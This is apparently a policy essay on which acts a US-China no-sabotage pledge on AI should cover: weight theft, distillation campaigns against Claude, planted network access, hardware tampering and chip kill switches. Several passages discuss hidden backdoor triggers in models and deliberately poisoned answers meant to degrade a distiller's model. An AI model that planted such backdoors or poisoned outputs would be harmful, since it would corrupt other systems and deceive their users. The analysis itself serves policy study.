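Governments' views on weight theft are likely to depend on who is ahead. American developers currently have the most to lose from it. But if China reaches AGI first, the US government may want to follow the advice in Stokes's CNAS report and steal the technology. Stokes thinks China's history of taking American intellectual property would justify this, though he concedes that US intelligence has not for decades been organised to collect technological secrets. If weight theft counted as sabotage, the US would give up this fallback in return for protection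 it would like now.

China also has reasons both for and against stealing model weights. Andrew Lohn, who leads a research team on AI and cybersecurity at Georgetown University, described them to a congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology* (2026). Anthropic was then giving its Mythos model only to selected partners, so China would have to steal it to learn what it could do. But Lohn thought Beijing feared depending on foreign models, partly because a developer can hide triggers in them. Running stolen weights in a military system would carry that risk.

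### The 2015 promise on commercial theft

Washington and Beijing have already made a declaratory pledge about one kind of spying. In 2014 the United States indicted five Chinese army officers for hacking American companies, and in the summer of 2015 it was threatening sanctions. On 25 September 2015, during Xi's visit to Washington, he and Barack Obama announced that "neither country's government will conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual property". The pledge covered "trade secrets or other confidential business information", but only theft "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The G20 countries endorsed almost the same words that November.

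The "competitive advantages" qualifier excluded spying for military or political purposes. Earlier that year, the US government had discovered that hackers, widely believed to be Chinese, had taken personnel records on about 22 million people. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, said one had to "salute" the Chinese for it and that American spies would have done the same. China would therefore break the promise if it stole model weights for a Chinese company but not if it stole them for its army, even though both could use the same copy.

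The promise seemed to work for a while. In *Red Line Drawn* (2016), the American security company FireEye examined 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for Chinese state interests. It counted 262 break-ins between early 2013 and mid-2016, 182 of them in the United States. The monthly total fell from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016.

But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the announcement. FireEye also credited Xi's reorganisation of the Chinese military, public exposure of the hackers, and American threats. It could count only the intrusions it detected, and it thought the remaining hackers had become more focused and were still breaking into companies. The promise may have helped, but these figures can't show how much.

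In October 2017 the US and Chinese governments said they would continue to carry out their 2015 commitments. The following March the US Trade Representative found that China was still hacking American companies for commercial secrets. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency (NSA), said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the agreement. A month later, US prosecutors charged two men with taking part in a hacking campaign, which the prosecutors linked to China's Ministry of State Security. The hackers had broken into companies that manage other firms' computers and used them to reach clients in at least a dozen countries. American officials said they were concerned that this violated the 2015 commitment, and China's foreign ministry accused them of fabricating facts.

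These findings came from the accuser, and no neutral body existed to check them. Still, several allied governments joined the December 2018 accusation, and there is good reason to think China resumed commercial hacking, if it had ever stopped. Lohn says he now hears less optimism that Beijing will restrain itself.

### How well the laboratories are protected

American developers therefore depend mainly on their own security. Lohn calls them "relative upstarts" with little experience of sophisticated spies, and notes that their business requires giving huge numbers of people access to their models. He finds the security requirements in California's and New York's frontier AI laws vague. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) identified 38 ways to steal weights and set out five levels of protection. It concluded that the highest level, meant to stop the most capable states, was not yet achievable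 and would need help from national security agencies.

*America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a more alarming report by the consultancy Gladstone AI, holds that the Chinese Communist Party has almost certainly penetrated every American frontier laboratory. Outsiders can't easily check that, and there appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a government stealing a frontier model's weights. In the best-documented theft, Linwei Ding, then a Google engineer, took files about the company's AI chips and supercomputers. A San Francisco jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026.

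### The distillation accusations of 2026

Anyone who can open an account can distill a model without defeating any of this security. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its model, Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of these to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the best known of the three. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours.

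Anthropic later accused Alibaba of a larger campaign, with more than 28.8 million exchanges through almost 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June 2026, according to OODA Loop's *Anthropic says Alibaba illicitly extracted Claude AI model capabilities*. That averages about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match, so to detect such a campaign a company has to notice similar questions coming from thousands of accounts. Google has also reported a distillation attack of 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare.

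The US government took up the complaint in April, when Kratsios sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", as reported in Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the federal cybersecurity agency issued a joint advisory, which SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) summarises. The agencies said Alibaba, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) since at least late 2024.

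China's commerce ministry replied to earlier accusations in July, arguing that some Chinese models had come out at about the same time as the leading American ones and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models, China Daily reported. The ministry answered the September advisory within a day. A spokesperson called the allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). The ministry threatened countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies.

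The ministry is right that the technique is ordinary. Anthropic calls distillation legitimate and says that developers routinely distil their own models. Apple pays Google for permission to distil Gemini, according to a CNAS commentary (2026). The American companies object to distillation without permission, through false accounts. The comparison with American firms is weaker than the ministry suggests, because some Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, have released models under licences that allow others to distil them.

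The accusations are harder to dismiss as groundless. Reuters examined more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents for *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) and found Chinese organisations using American models' output in increasingly sophisticated ways.

Americans disagree about what to call distillation attacks. Anthropic has described them as "systematic industrial espionage", and the security expert Dmitri Alperovitch, quoted by Just Security, calls them "theft via distillation". But Anthropic has also asked Congress to clarify that the attacks are illegal, which suggests that the law is unclear. Lohn isn't sure that US laws on hacking, copyright or economic espionage prohibit them.

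Under the impairment test, distillation is further from sabotage than weight theft is. The distiller uses the service as it normally works, though against the provider's rules, and gets a less exact copy. A pledge between governments might not cover distillation anyway, because the accused are companies. The American agencies wrote that the campaigns went on "likely with Chinese government awareness", but SecureWorld notes that they gave no direct evidence of state direction. Awareness alone would not be a breach even under the 2015 wording, because a government had to "knowingly support" theft to violate it.

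### False answers for suspected distillers

American countermeasures against distillation may come closer to sabotage than distillation does. A person familiar with the matter told The Business Times that Z.AI missed its planned November 2026 release of GLM-5.5 partly because American safeguards had improved.

A provider that closes a suspicious account or removes a feature is only refusing to supply something, much like a government that refuses an export licence. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action* (Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that in October Anthropic stopped letting users edit a conversation's history, a feature that had helped distillers extract Claude's reasoning.

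In the September advisory, the three agencies went further and recommended that companies secretly give suspected distillers worse answers, for example with shallower reasoning or a different style. They did not recommend false answers, and the alternative lines of reasoning they suggested were supposed to be correct. This is deceptive, but it is still a denial measure, because the distiller gets worse answers than it expected and training on them won't damage a model.

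Deliberately false answers are different because they can have the same result as an intruder poisoning the training data. Suppose a provider slips subtle errors into the computer code it sends to a laboratory it suspects of distillation. The laboratory trains its model on the code, the model gets worse at programming, and nobody there knows why. The laboratory can go back to an earlier version of its model, but it has lost time and computing power. Such tampering is plausible because, according to Lohn, a leak of Anthropic's code in spring 2026 exposed a routine for poisoning models trained to copy its product.

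The provider can reply that it never touched the rival's model. The laboratory took the answers under a false name and chose to train on them. This kind of trap has a precedent. In the early 1980s a KGB officer gave French intelligence a list of the Western technology that Soviet agents were trying to steal. Gus Weiss, who worked on the US National Security Council, later wrote that the CIA arranged for the agents to get flawed versions, and that defective plans disrupted chemical plants and a tractor factory. Although the Soviet agents were stealing, the CIA was trying to make Soviet factories fail, which most people would call sabotage.

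If a government orders false answers to ruin a rival's model, that should therefore count as sabotage, even if the rival obtained the answers by fraud, just as a householder may lock the fridge against a burglar but may not poison the food. The false answers could also harm bystanders. Anthropic found that the resellers who supply distillers mix the distillers' requests with those of ordinary customers, so false code meant for a Chinese laboratory could end up in the software of a hospital that used the same reseller.

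A company that poisoned its answers on its own initiative would not break a pledge between governments. If the NSA had recommended false answers in its advisory, Beijing could reasonably have blamed Washington for the results.

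## Access planted in a rival's networks in advance

An intruder who can copy files from a laboratory's network can often alter or delete them too. Some government hackers keep such access for years without altering or deleting anything. This pre-positioned access may be no more than an administrator's stolen password or a small program that waits for instructions. It is hard to classify under the impairment test because access kept for reading messages may look exactly like access kept for stopping a data centre's pumps.

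### Why one foothold serves two purposes

In *Cyber conflict and international humanitarian law* (2012), the cybersecurity scholar Herbert Lin distinguishes cyber attack from cyber exploitation. A cyber attack, which is close to impairment, is an attempt to "alter, disrupt, deceive, degrade, or destroy" a rival's computer systems or the information in them. Cyber exploitation is spying by computer. The intruder breaks in to obtain information and tries to leave everything working normally, ideally so that the user never notices.

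Espionage and sabotage require much the same tools. Lin divides any offensive tool into access (a route to the target), a vulnerability (a weakness to exploit on arrival) and a payload (what the tool then does). A spy and a saboteur can use the same access and vulnerability and differ only in the payload, which an intruder with a working connection can replace remotely. Suppose a hacker leaves a program on a laboratory's server that only runs whatever code its controller sends. The controller could send code that copies documents one day and code that wipes the disks the next. An engineer who found the program beforehand could not have known whether it would be used for spying or sabotage.

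In *The Cybersecurity Dilemma*, the political scientist Ben Buchanan explains how this ambiguity could lead to conflict. He builds on the older idea of a security dilemma, in which a state arms to protect itself, its neighbour sees a threat and arms too, and both end up less safe. A state can build a missile at home and aim it later, but a precise cyberattack usually requires hackers to enter the target well in advance, study it and adapt their code to what they find. So a government that only wants the option of striking in some future war has to break in during peacetime.

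Governments also break into foreign networks to defend their own. Buchanan describes an operation, known from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, in which the NSA penetrated five computers that Chinese hackers were using against American networks. The NSA found the hackers' future targets and the source code of their tools. But even a defensive intrusion threatens the network's owner. Buchanan points out that the hackers who wiped computers at Sony and the Saudi oil company Aramco needed no more access than a defensive intrusion would provide. A government that discovers an intruder has to guess the intruder's purpose and may get it wrong.

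There is less evidence that such mistakes lead to escalation. Buchanan and Cunningham (2020), in *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, note that academic studies have found little correlation between cyberattacks and escalation, in peacetime or in war. One explanation is that most attacks do too little damage to provoke anybody. But a government that thought its rival was weeks away from superintelligence would have far more at stake than in ordinary hacking. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), a commentary on MAIM, warns that the spying MAIM requires could cause escalation, partly because watching a rival's progress is hard to distinguish from stealing its secrets.

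### Volt Typhoon

The best-known case of access planted in advance involves a Chinese hacking group that Microsoft exposed in May 2023 and calls Volt Typhoon. According to *Major Cyber Incident* (Bamber and Shelley, 2026), Microsoft concluded with medium confidence that the group wanted to be able to disrupt communications between the United States and Asia in a future crisis.

The following February, the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA and the FBI were more certain. In *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, they judged "with high confidence" that the group was preparing to disrupt physical services. Agencies from Australia, Canada, Britain and New Zealand joined the advisory. The hackers had broken into the networks of communications, energy, transport and water organisations, including some on Guam, a Pacific island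 with large American military bases. They had kept access to some victims' networks for at least five years.

Once inside, the hackers rarely used malware. They logged in with real passwords and used the network's own administrative tools, so investigators had to infer their purpose from their behaviour. The agencies suspected more than espionage for several reasons. After stealing passwords, the hackers did little except explore the network, and they came back to keep the passwords current. They probably copied one victim's password database from three servers over four years. Security companies also reported that the hackers did not take other data, which a spy normally would. The hackers tried manufacturers' default passwords on systems that run physical equipment, and in one confirmed case they reached a control system and were in a position to reach another. The agencies warned that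 such access would let the hackers tamper with the heating and cooling of server rooms, which is close to what Hendrycks and colleagues have in mind for AI data centres.

This reasoning is convincing for a water utility, which has few secrets worth five years of effort. It is weaker for telephone companies, which are prime targets for spies. Another Chinese group, Salt Typhoon, took call records from American phone companies, and US officials have mostly treated that as espionage. An intruder who steals nothing today may also be keeping the access to spy later. Even specialists find Volt Typhoon hard to label. Bamber and Shelley, writing for a European database of cyber incidents, call it an espionage campaign while reporting the assessment that it was preparing to disrupt vital services.

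China denies responsibility for the Volt Typhoon intrusions into US infrastructure. *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks* (Benton Institute) reports that Chinese officials, who had usually blamed a criminal group, linked the intrusions to American support for Taiwan at a meeting in Geneva in December 2024. *China Sort of Admits to Being Behind Volt Typhoon* (Schneier, 2025) quotes The Wall Street Journal's account, in which a former US official called the remarks "indirect and somewhat ambiguous" but said most of the American delegation took them as a tacit admission and a warning. China's foreign ministry rejected the report.

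Public exposure has not stopped Volt Typhoon. In early 2024 the FBI disrupted a network of hijacked routers that the group used to hide its traffic. Kapko (2026), in *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network*, reports that the group then relied more on a system that researchers at the telecoms company Lumen call Silent Train. The hackers link hijacked routers and other devices into a chain, work through it for about four hours, and then take it apart. They can build a new one in less than two minutes. Lumen has notified hundreds of victims, including energy and water companies, defence contractors and universities. DiMolfetta (2026), in *China's 'Volt Typhoon' quietly built another hacking network following US crackdown*, cites sources who said the operation had also affected Energy Department facilities. Kapko does not list AI laboratories among the victims, but they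 depend on several of the affected industries.

### The National Time Service Center

On 19 October 2025 China's Ministry of State Security made a similar accusation against the United States. It said the NSA had broken into the National Time Service Center in Xi'an, which generates China's standard time. Power grids, telephone networks and banks need clocks that agree closely, so a fault at the center could spread widely.

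CGTN's *China reports seizing solid evidence of US NSA cyber intrusion* (2025) reports China's allegation that from March 2022 the NSA used a flaw in a foreign phone brand's messaging service to steal data from staff members' phones. In April 2023 the NSA allegedly began using stolen passwords to enter the centre's computers. Between August 2023 and June 2024 it allegedly deployed 42 hacking tools and tried to penetrate the ground-based timing system to plant the means to "paralyze or destroy it". The NSA would neither confirm nor deny this, according to CyberScoop's *China’s spy agency accuses NSA of yearslong attack*.

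Associated Press' *China accuses U.S. National Security Agency of using ‘special cyberattack weapons’* (2025) pointed out that the ministry's announcement contained no evidence. China's national computer emergency response team, CNCERT, published the technical details separately. It sorted the tools into three groups, for keeping a foothold, building encrypted tunnels and stealing data. None was for causing damage. CNCERT described the intruders' aim as long-term penetration and theft of secrets, and mentioned the attempt on the timing system only briefly, without technical detail. The charge of planned sabotage therefore goes further than the published evidence.

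That evidence doesn't rule out sabotage, though. CNCERT found that the main data-stealing program could not steal anything by itself. It loaded separate modules on its controller's command, and investigators identified 25 of them. If the account is accurate, the controller could presumably have sent a destructive module through the same program, which is the possibility Lin described in 2012.

The Record's *China claims it caught US attempting cyberattack on national time center* notes that neither China's allies nor private security companies had backed China's claim. No independent investigation is known to have settled it since. The American case against Volt Typhoon is better supported, because other governments and several companies contributed to it and the agencies explained how they inferred the hackers' purpose from their behaviour. But both governments say they found a foreign intruder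 in a system the public relies on, and concluded that it was preparing sabotage. If each also regards its own intrusions as ordinary intelligence work, both could sign a no-sabotage pledge without withdrawing their hackers from the other's networks.

### Arguments for and against counting access as sabotage

One argument for counting planted access as sabotage starts with systems that seem to hold nothing a spy would want. If a foreign government keeps a way into the network that controls a city's water pumps, the obvious explanation is that it may want to shut the pumps down.

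Access can also be useful before anyone orders an attack. A government that suspects its power grid is vulnerable may be more cautious in a crisis. If the Americans in Geneva understood the Chinese remarks correctly, Beijing was already using Volt Typhoon in this way.

Timing is another reason for the pledge to cover planted access. Hackers may need months to get into a data centre's cooling controls and learn how they work, but chips can overheat within minutes once the cooling fails. A government that renounces only the final command can complete all the preparation and wait, and by the time it breaks the pledge, the victim has no opportunity to object. The law on naval mines is comparable, since laying mines in another country's harbour is a hostile act even before a ship hits one. The comparison is imperfect because a mine will explode unless somebody removes it, while planted access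 does nothing without an order.

The simplest argument against calling planted access sabotage is that nothing has broken yet. Lee (2026), in *Dark models*, takes this view of Chinese hacking in Taiwan, writing that "even if the hackers switch nothing off, it is still espionage". In an operation Lee describes from July 2026, AI agents took more than 2,500 personnel records from Taiwanese government systems, which fits that view. The agents then turned to the nuclear safety agency and several energy companies, which fits it less easily.

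Intruders often impair something in the systems they enter. CNCERT says the hackers at the time centre had to switch off antivirus software before using an early version of one tool, and CISA says Volt Typhoon deleted selected logs. Although a lawyer could call either act damage to the victim's security system, counting such acts as sabotage would make nearly every break-in sabotage, including one by a spy who only reads email. It makes more sense to disregard changes that an intruder makes solely to stay hidden, provided they don't affect the system's normal work.

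Defenders of planted access also argue that every capable state does it. The New York Times reported in 2019 that the United States had placed code in Russia's power grid, partly as a warning, though Trump denied it. If the practice is common, a ban would require each government to give up something it values and might tempt them all to cheat. A ban would then be less likely to work, though the practice could still do harm.

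The harder problem is checking compliance. No government will let a rival search its intelligence service for stolen passwords, and victims may not notice an intruder for five years. Lumen's researchers concede that their view of Silent Train is incomplete. A ban could still be useful, because a victim that found a foothold could complain before anything broke. But the ban would also lead governments to exchange more accusations based on evidence that outsiders can't examine, as in the time centre case.

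### What a spy could learn from email and from cooling controls

The claim that some systems have no intelligence value needs to be tested against the systems an AI laboratory uses. The laboratory's email server clearly has a great deal of intelligence value, because messages can reveal what the researchers plan to train, which experiments have failed and who is thinking of leaving. Espionage could therefore explain why an intruder had access to the server. But the intruder could also use that access to delete mailboxes, or to send an order from a director's account to halt a training run.

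Access to the cooling controls would also have some intelligence value, though it looks more useful for sabotage. Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling system's readings show how hard the data centre is working. A large training run can keep thousands of chips busy for weeks, while demand from customers tends to rise and fall with the time of day. Under MAIM, a government would have a strong reason to find out whether a rival has begun a major run, and these readings could help it do so.

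A spy, however, only needs to read the temperatures, not change them. A copy of the operator's records would often be enough, and electricity use would reveal much the same thing. Access that lets an intruder stop the pumps is therefore far more useful to a saboteur than to a spy.

The equipment often doesn't separate access for reading from access for giving commands, so a pledge can't easily permit one and forbid the other. Modbus, a communication protocol from 1979 that many industrial and building controllers still use, has no built-in way to check who is sending a command. On such a network, anyone who can read a pump's speed can probably also stop it.

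### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

The UN experts' 2015 norm is against damaging critical infrastructure or impairing its use "to provide services to the public". The norm covers only acts by a state that are "contrary to its obligations under international law", so a government can answer a complaint by arguing that the act was lawful.

As worded, the norm doesn't cover access alone. An intruder who gains access to a water company's network but leaves the water flowing has neither damaged the company's systems nor impaired its service. Planting access is arguably the first step towards a violation, but the experts did not prohibit preparation. They could have prohibited it, as many criminal codes do for certain crimes.

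This also affects the time centre case. The Record suggests that the alleged hacking might not breach the UN norms because the centre has military uses. That reason is doubtful, because the centre also serves banks and power companies. A better reason is that the clocks kept working, even by China's account.

Whether an AI data centre counts as critical infrastructure depends largely on which state it is in. In 2021 a later group of UN experts left each state to decide which of its infrastructure is critical. Britain added data centres to its list in September 2024. A state can also add something after an attack, though rivals may not accept such a late addition. The United States added election systems in January 2017, after Russian interference in the 2016 election.

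The phrase about public services also makes it unclear which data centres are covered. A data centre that runs a hospital's records or answers millions of customers' questions serves the public, but one that is only training an unreleased model arguably does not, although it may be the one a rival most wants to stop. Many data centres do both, and their owners can switch chips between the two. The power station that supplies them would normally qualify, but an attacker could target the cooling instead. A no-sabotage pledge would do better to name data centres used for AI than to rely on the UN definition.

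### A rule based on the type of system

A possible compromise would ban hidden access to the systems that control the physical equipment of a rival's AI projects, such as cooling, power and fire suppression, and treat access to office systems like any other espionage. A government that kept hidden access to the cooling controls would break this rule, whatever it intended to do with that access.

The advantage of the ban is that nobody has to prove intent. Engineers can often tell from logs and stolen passwords which machines an intruder entered, even when they can't tell why. Intelligence services would give up little, because they can get most of what they learn from the controls in other ways. The ban would also cover the footholds that a frightened government is most likely to mistake for an imminent attack.

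The rule's weak point is that an intruder can wait in a network connected to the controls. American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon mostly sat in office networks from which it could move into control systems. A hacker could do the same at a laboratory, keep the password for the cooling controls and stay within the rule until the day of the attack. Banning access to every connected network would solve this in theory, but it would also ban most spying on the laboratory. The laboratory can help by separating its office network from the controls, though Stuxnet reached isolated control systems on a USB stick.

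The computers that train the model are harder to classify. They hold the weights, which a spy most wants to copy, and someone with enough access to copy the weights may also be able to corrupt them. If the rule covers these computers, it also prohibits most theft of weights over a network, which governments may not have meant to give up. If the rule leaves them out, it protects the laboratory's pumps better than its model. Drafters who want to keep weight theft outside the pledge would probably have to accept that weaker protection for the model and rely on the ban on actual tampering.

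The pledge would also have to address access that hackers already have. Lin asks a similar question about the end of a cyber conflict, which is whether each side would have to tell the other what it had planted, as armies do when they clear mines. A pledge that prohibits only new intrusions would let hackers who got in five years ago stay. If it prohibits keeping access, they have to leave, but disclosing where they had been would expose their methods and the flaws they used elsewhere. If both governments agreed to withdraw without disclosing anything, neither could tell whether the other's hackers had left or were just hiding better.

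## Tampered hardware and chips that can be disabled remotely

A government that can access equipment before its rival receives it may not need to break into the rival's network. It can secretly tamper with the hardware or openly require the manufacturer to build in a way to switch it off. The CIA's scheme to supply Soviet spies with flawed Western technology combined tampering, theft and export control.

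### The Farewell Dossier

In March 1974 President Nixon approved guidelines that barred exports of the most powerful computers to communist countries. Weiss recounts in *The Farewell Dossier*, an article in the CIA's journal, that Soviet engineers then had to build such machines themselves, with any help Line X, the KGB's network for stealing foreign technology, could give. Weiss, who had run the study behind the guidelines, learned in 1981 that Line X had met two-thirds to three-quarters of its targets.

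The source was Vladimir Vetrov, code-named Farewell, the KGB officer working for the French who supplied some 4,000 documents. In January 1982 Weiss proposed to William Casey, the CIA director, that the United States supply doctored versions of the items Line X still wanted, which would "appear genuine but would later fail". American companies helped prepare them. According to Weiss, rigged computer chips ended up in Soviet military equipment and flawed turbines were installed on a gas pipeline.

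Weiss thought the plan would work even if the KGB discovered it, because Soviet officials would then distrust everything Line X had collected. Likewise, if an AI laboratory's engineers found one doctored chip among 50,000, they would have to question the rest, and every model trained on those chips.

Weiss was well placed to know about the operation, but he is hardly neutral, since it was his idea. He says it was a great success and that the Soviets never detected it, which leaves outsiders little to check.

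A reported huge explosion on a Siberian gas pipeline is the most famous part of the story and the most doubtful. The Moscow Times' *CIA Sabotage 'Helped Crush Soviet Economy'* reported Thomas Reed's claim, in a 2004 memoir, that doctored control software caused it. Reed, who had served with Weiss on the National Security Council, wrote that the software reset pumps and valves until the pressure burst the pipe. Weiss mentions the turbines but no explosion.

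Reed's account is poor evidence of what tampering can achieve, because little supports it except his memory. Vasily Pchelintsev, who headed the KGB office in the region in 1982, called it "rubbish" in The Moscow Times' *KGB Veteran Denies CIA Caused '82 Blast*. The only gas explosion he knew of that year happened in April, but Reed put his in the summer. A government commission blamed the April explosion on construction workers, who had neither put a bend in the pipe to let it expand nor weighed it down in the marsh, and crews repaired the damage in a day. Pchelintsev had his own reasons to deny that the CIA had fooled his service. However, Unredacted's *Agent Farewell and the Siberian Pipeline Explosion* (2013), a blog post from the National Security Archive in Washington that retells Reed's story, acknowledges that the archive had found no US government documents about the explosion.

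### When the victim stole the goods

The Soviet Union had little ground to complain about defects in turbines it had stolen, but whether the theft excuses the tampering is a separate question. Weiss also describes a milder trick that makes a useful comparison. In the 1970s Line X tried to buy an embargoed computer through a front company. American officials intercepted the container and replaced the computer with sandbags. The Soviet buyers lost their money and some time, but every machine they already owned still worked, so this was a denial measure.

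The impairment test is hard to apply to goods that were never sound, such as a faulty turbine, but it is easy to apply to the system they are installed in, such as a pipeline. A part that fails on the test bench costs its buyer the price of the part, while one that passes inspection and then brings down a working system has impaired something the buyer already had. Similarly, a chip with a hidden fault could corrupt a training run that thousands of sound chips were carrying out. That would be sabotage of the run, whether the laboratory had stolen the chip or bought it honestly.

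An owner who only disables stolen goods is in a stronger position. In 2022 Russian troops took farm machinery worth about $5 million from a dealer in the occupied Ukrainian city of Melitopol. CNN reported that some of it travelled as far as Chechnya, where the thieves found that someone had locked it remotely. The lock stopped the tractors from starting but didn't damage anything else.

A smuggled AI chip that shuts itself down in China differs from these tractors because Nvidia did sell the chip, perhaps to a company in Malaysia that resold it, and the Chinese laboratory that ended up with it probably paid more than the list price. The resale broke American export law, which Beijing doesn't accept as binding on Chinese buyers. Beijing would therefore see the shutdown as a foreign government destroying the value of Chinese property, even though Washington would see it as a lock on contraband.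 A pledge that allowed states to disable "stolen" equipment would have to specify whose law determines what counts as stolen.

Hendrycks and colleagues suggest a different trap for thieves. AI companies could announce, truthfully or as a bluff, that they have hidden backdoors in their model weights, so anyone who stole and used the weights would risk exposing themselves. This would exploit the distrust that Weiss was counting on, but through a public warning. A bluff would not impair any system, but if a government used a real backdoor to make the thief's systems fail, that would be functional interference.

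### Hidden listening functions and the norms against tampering

Governments have more often tampered with equipment to spy on its users. The Washington Post reported in 2020 that for decades the CIA and West German intelligence secretly owned Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold weakened cipher machines to more than 100 governments. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden describe how the NSA intercepted network equipment on its way to foreign customers, added implants and sent it on.

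A router that copies its traffic to a spy still works as a router, so the copying is espionage under the impairment test. But an implant that can receive instructions may be able to do more than listen, which makes it much like a hidden foothold in a network. It is also harder to remove, because engineers can reinstall software but may have to throw away a compromised chip, and a laboratory short of chips can't easily do that.

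Two sets of international norms deal with such tampering. The UN experts' 2015 norm asks states only to take "reasonable steps" to protect supply chains and to seek to prevent "the use of harmful hidden functions". Because of the word "harmful", a government could argue that the norm doesn't cover an implant it uses only for spying.

The Global Commission on the Stability of Cyberspace, a group of former officials and technical experts, proposed a more direct rule in 2018. Under it, neither states nor anyone else should tamper with products and services in development or production if doing so "may substantially impair the stability of cyberspace". The commission said it did not mean to prohibit targeted action that posed little risk to the network as a whole, such as intercepting and altering a limited number of devices for military espionage or a criminal investigation.

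The exception would cover most of what the NSA did to routers. It might also cover a shipment of doctored chips to a single AI laboratory, because the laboratory could lose a year's work while the rest of the internet ran normally. The commission wanted to protect a network that everyone shares, whereas a no-sabotage pledge is supposed to protect particular projects from a particular rival. Drafters could borrow the commission's rule against tampering but would need to drop the requirement of harm to the stability of cyberspace.

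### Location checks and locks

Neither norm covers a function that the seller discloses. Hendrycks and colleagues propose several such functions for AI chips, which manufacturers could add by updating firmware, the code closest to the hardware, without redesigning the chip. The mildest is a location check. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs a reply with a secret key, and the server measures the delay. A signal in optical fibre covers about 200 kilometres in a millisecond and has to travel both ways, so a chip whose reply arrives within one millisecond can be at most about 100 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer without extracting the key.

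Several such servers can narrow down the position. Hendrycks and colleagues expect an accuracy of tens to hundreds of kilometres, and Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) cites an estimate from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, of about 20 miles at best. That is enough to tell Malaysia from most of China, but not always enough to tell Singapore from the Malaysian data centres across the strait.

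Hendrycks and colleagues would go beyond checking a chip's location and let the chip disable or restrict itself. With geofencing, a chip shuts down or limits its functions if it is in an unauthorised place. With periodic licensing, a chip stops working unless its provider regularly issues a new cryptographic signature. Other restrictions would let a chip connect only to approved chips, or run finished models but not train new ones. A sensor could also detect that someone was moving the chip and disable it. Hendrycks and colleagues don't expect these controls to be perfect.

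Licensing has been compared to the iPhone's remote lock. The comparison is weaker than it looks because an iPhone's owner decides when to lock it, while a licensed chip's owner would depend on the provider, which would depend on its government.

Chips that need periodic licences to keep running raise the same problem as software that must contact its seller to confirm a licence. The provider can disable such a chip by no longer sending signatures, and an official could describe this as declining to renew. If every shutdown of this kind counted as a refusal to supply, a government could avoid any ban on sabotage by ordering firmware that requires periodic licences. Withholding a signature should therefore count as impairing a chip the laboratory has bought outright, but not one it rented for a fixed term that has ended.

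### What the Chip Security Act would require

The US Congress is close to requiring location checks or something similar. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42 to 0 for an amended version of the Chip Security Act, which dates from May 2025, according to wtfvote.us' *Chip Security Act*. On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach it to the annual defence policy bill. His was the last approval the sponsors needed, according to Faisal (2026) in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*. Congress had not yet passed the bill, but it has passed a defence policy bill every year for more than half a century.

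The committee's version gives the Commerce Department up to a year to require a "chip security mechanism" on advanced chips that leave the country. The mechanism must show, as far as practicable, whether someone has illegally diverted a chip, but it need not be electronic. *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), an earlier draft, lists inspections at the customer's site, certificates from American companies that keep control of their own chips, and signals to a trusted server. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that the inspections are only "periodic", so a customer who knew the date could move chips beforehand.

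The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia's representatives responded "yeah, of course we can do this" in private technical discussions, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives never put this in writing, and Nvidia did not comment.

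Supporters of the bill say it has nothing to do with remote disabling. *The Chip Security Act*, a page from the campaigning arm of the Center for AI Safety, which Hendrycks runs, claims that the bill "explicitly forbids" kill switches. But the sentence it quotes only prevents anyone from reading the bill as *requiring* mechanisms that could hinder a chip, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism", and a Chinese official would be right to notice that this does not forbid them. If the sentence survives in the final text, the Commerce Department could not use this law to demand such a mechanism, but Nvidia could still install one by choice, and Congress could require one later.

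### The H20 dispute

Chinese officials had raised the issue long before the bill reached this stage. The US government stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 in April 2025 but reversed that decision in July. On 31 July the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain alleged "backdoor" risks in the chip. The regulator pointed out that American lawmakers wanted tracking functions in exported chips, and that American AI experts had described Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technology as mature. It published no evidence that anyone had found such a function in an H20.

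Nvidia said its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", in a statement quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential Kill Switch Feature in Exported Chips* (2025). The company was responding to both the Chinese regulator and American advocates of such switches. It argued that hackers could also use any secret way into a chip, and rejected the comparison with a phone's remote lock because the phone's user controls that function.

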